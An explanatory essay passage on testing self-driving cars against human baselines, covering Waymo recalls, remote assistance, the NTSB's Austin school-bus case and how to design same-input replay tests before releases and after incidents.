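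Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened another inquiry because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

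The operators' old runs remain usable after a software update, as they would in Butter-Bench. But if the company moves a camera or adds a sensor, the operators have to repeat at least the cases that the change could affect.

### The rest of the service

Companies can make a service safer without improving its driving software. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. NHTSA reports that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure. Another recall covered cars that might enter closed construction zones on freeways. The first step in that case, according to NHTSA, was to restrict freeway driving.

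Neither step made the software better at recognising a flood or a closed road from its sensors. A test of the policy alone might have produced the same score before and after, even though passengers were safer. Conversely, a policy that does well in dry conditions is dangerous if the company sends it out in a storm, and a dirty lens can spoil the pictures that a good policy depends on. Testers can include a dirty lens as a disturbance, but they can't tell from the result how often the company cleans its cameras.

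Remote staff are also part of the service. In remote driving, as Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested it, a person steers and brakes from a distance. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself and a person gives it advice on request. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that all seven use remote assistants and that none would disclose how often. Most said their assistants don't steer, although Tesla's can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

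This secrecy makes it hard to interpret a comparison with people. If assistants help a car once a month, its safety record mostly reflects the software. If they help several times a day, the record reflects both the software and the assistants, and the software might do much worse alone.

The companies also reported one-way delays to Markey's office, ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the US and 250 for those overseas. Such delays would matter a great deal for steering, but less for a yes-or-no question, unless the scene changes before the answer arrives.

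### When the remote assistant is wrong

A remote assistant is much like the operator in a same-input test, because she has to judge the scene from what the car sends her. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which an assistant misjudged the scene.

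On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

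This happened two months after Waymo had finished updating the cars. The cars in the recall report had driven on because they calculated that they were in the way, but this one had requested help and received a wrong answer. Testing the new software on the autumn incidents might have confirmed that Waymo had fixed the earlier fault, but it wouldn't have revealed that an assistant could fail to recognise a stopped bus.

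The case also shows that operators are fallible, since the operator gave wrong advice after the car had first responded correctly. One mistake can't show whether the pictures were too poor, because other people might have answered correctly from the same screen. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't describe what the operator saw.

Markey's report suggests two other possible explanations, a slow connection and the lack of a US driving licence. The second is unlikely because this assistant was in Michigan. Waymo requires only a local licence for assistants who work overseas, about half of the total. Waymo had told Markey's office that its software can reject an assistant's suggestions. It didn't do so in this case, although its own cameras could have detected the flashing lights and stop arms.

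Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the car did nothing unusual if the standard is what drivers around it do. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December 2025 recall. That comparison is relevant to how much danger the cars add to the roads, but the law doesn't allow a car to pass a loading school bus just because other drivers do.

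### Which human should a vehicle match?

A person in the driver's seat has different inputs from an operator who sees only a vehicle's sensor data. The driver can turn her head, hear a siren and feel the tyres slip. The car may have a laser scanner (lidar) and cameras on every side. The following invented success rates are for a car that has lidar but no microphone.

| Situation | Driver in the seat | Operator with the car's data | Car |
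|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist on a dark road | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| Siren from a hidden ambulance | 90% | 50% | 50% |

On the dark road, the car does better than an ordinary driver, but the operator's score shows that it could do better still. With the ambulance, the car matches the operator, so a same-input test shows no gap. The car is still much worse than the driver it would replace, and the way to fix that is to add a microphone.

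Even with equal data, matching the operator may be too low a standard. A person can look closely at only one part of a screen at a time, while software can process every camera at once. If an operator misses a cyclist behind the car because she was watching the road ahead, that doesn't show that it is acceptable for the software to miss him too.

The human baseline that regulators use is mostly a driver sitting in the car. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, includes a model of a "competent and careful" driver reacting to a car that cuts in. The driver notices the danger once the other car has moved more than 37.5 cm sideways, takes 0.4 seconds to judge it and needs another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels 19 metres in those 1.15 seconds. The model assumes that the driver has a clear view of the other car and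 is looking at it.

The UN has since drafted wider rules for automated driving. These also refer to a competent and careful human driver, but they apply to many situations that such a simple formula can't cover. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't define what those drivers can see, but the natural reading is that they look through the windscreen and use their mirrors.

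Waymo has its own reference driver, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict". In simulated crashes, this imaginary driver is never drunk or tired and never looks away from the danger, which makes NIEON a stricter standard than the average driver. But it still represents a person looking at the road, not someone who has only the car's sensor data.

These standards and a same-input baseline cannot replace each other. A regulator deciding whether a car should be on the road needs to compare it with a human driver in the seat. An engineer deciding whether to improve the software or the sensors also needs to compare it with a human operator who works from the same sensor data as the car.

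### Before a release and after an incident

A company can use past recalls to choose which situations to test before its next release. For Waymo, these would include stopped school buses, flooded roads and closed construction zones. Suppose operators respond correctly in 285 of 300 simulated encounters with stopped school buses, the current software in 288 and the new version in 240. The company could see that the new version was worse without any human runs, but the operators' runs would help to show whether its 60 failures were avoidable. If the operators responded correctly in 55 of those 60 encounters, the company should delay the release.

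The simulation should also include parked buses, because otherwise a car that stops for every yellow bus would get a perfect score. If the car can ask for help, some runs should include a real assistant using her usual screen. Testing this way can reveal a fault like the one in Austin before a car meets a real school bus.

After an incident, investigators can show the recorded sensor data to people who weren't involved. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (Cusipuma, Ortega and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test that gave people and models the same footage, though it didn't study incidents or test driving. Nine volunteers and six models that answer questions about images saw seven five-second clips from dashboard cameras in Peru. Each answered 15 questions per clip, such as whether the situation was dangerous and what would have had to happen for the driver to crash.

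The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the patterns of answers were. The models resembled each other on every type of question. People agreed strongly on the multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on the hypothetical ones.

The analysis measures agreement rather than accuracy because it doesn't use correct answers. Six models could agree and all be wrong. Nobody controlled a vehicle, so the results also can't provide a success rate or a human-machine gap. A test used to investigate an incident should ask a question whose answer investigators can check. For example, one of the Peruvian scenes shows a police officer waving a driver through a red light, and investigators could ask whether the driver should go.

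The Austin case suits such a replay well. Investigators could show one group of people the assistant's screen and another group everything the car's cameras recorded, then ask both groups whether the bus's signals were active.

| Assistant's screen | Full camera recordings | Where to look for the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Most answer correctly | Most answer correctly | The assistant's attention or training, and the car's failure to reject the answer |
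| Most answer wrongly | Most answer correctly | The screen, the video compression or the connection |
| Most answer wrongly | Most answer wrongly | The cameras |

The participants shouldn't know which clips come from incidents, since people who expect a mistake will look harder. Investigators should therefore mix in uneventful clips, including some of buses with their signals off. They should also use the original wording of the question and the same time limit. Asking "Is this a school bus with active signals?" tells people where to look, so their answers can't show whether they would have noticed the bus by themselves.

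Answers to questions don't show how a person would have driven, however. To find that out, investigators have to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let an operator take over. The recording is then reliable only until she does something the car didn't. If she brakes earlier, the simulator can only estimate how the driver behind her would have reacted.

The starting point of the replay can also decide the result. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph before it braked. NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. If the replay begins when the child comes into view, it tests only how fast people react. A driver who takes 1.15 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 12.5 metres to stop from 17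 mph, but only about 6.5 metres from 10 mph. To test caution, the replay has to begin a block earlier, while the operator can still choose her speed. She also needs a reason to arrive on time, or she may drive past the school more slowly than any real driver would.
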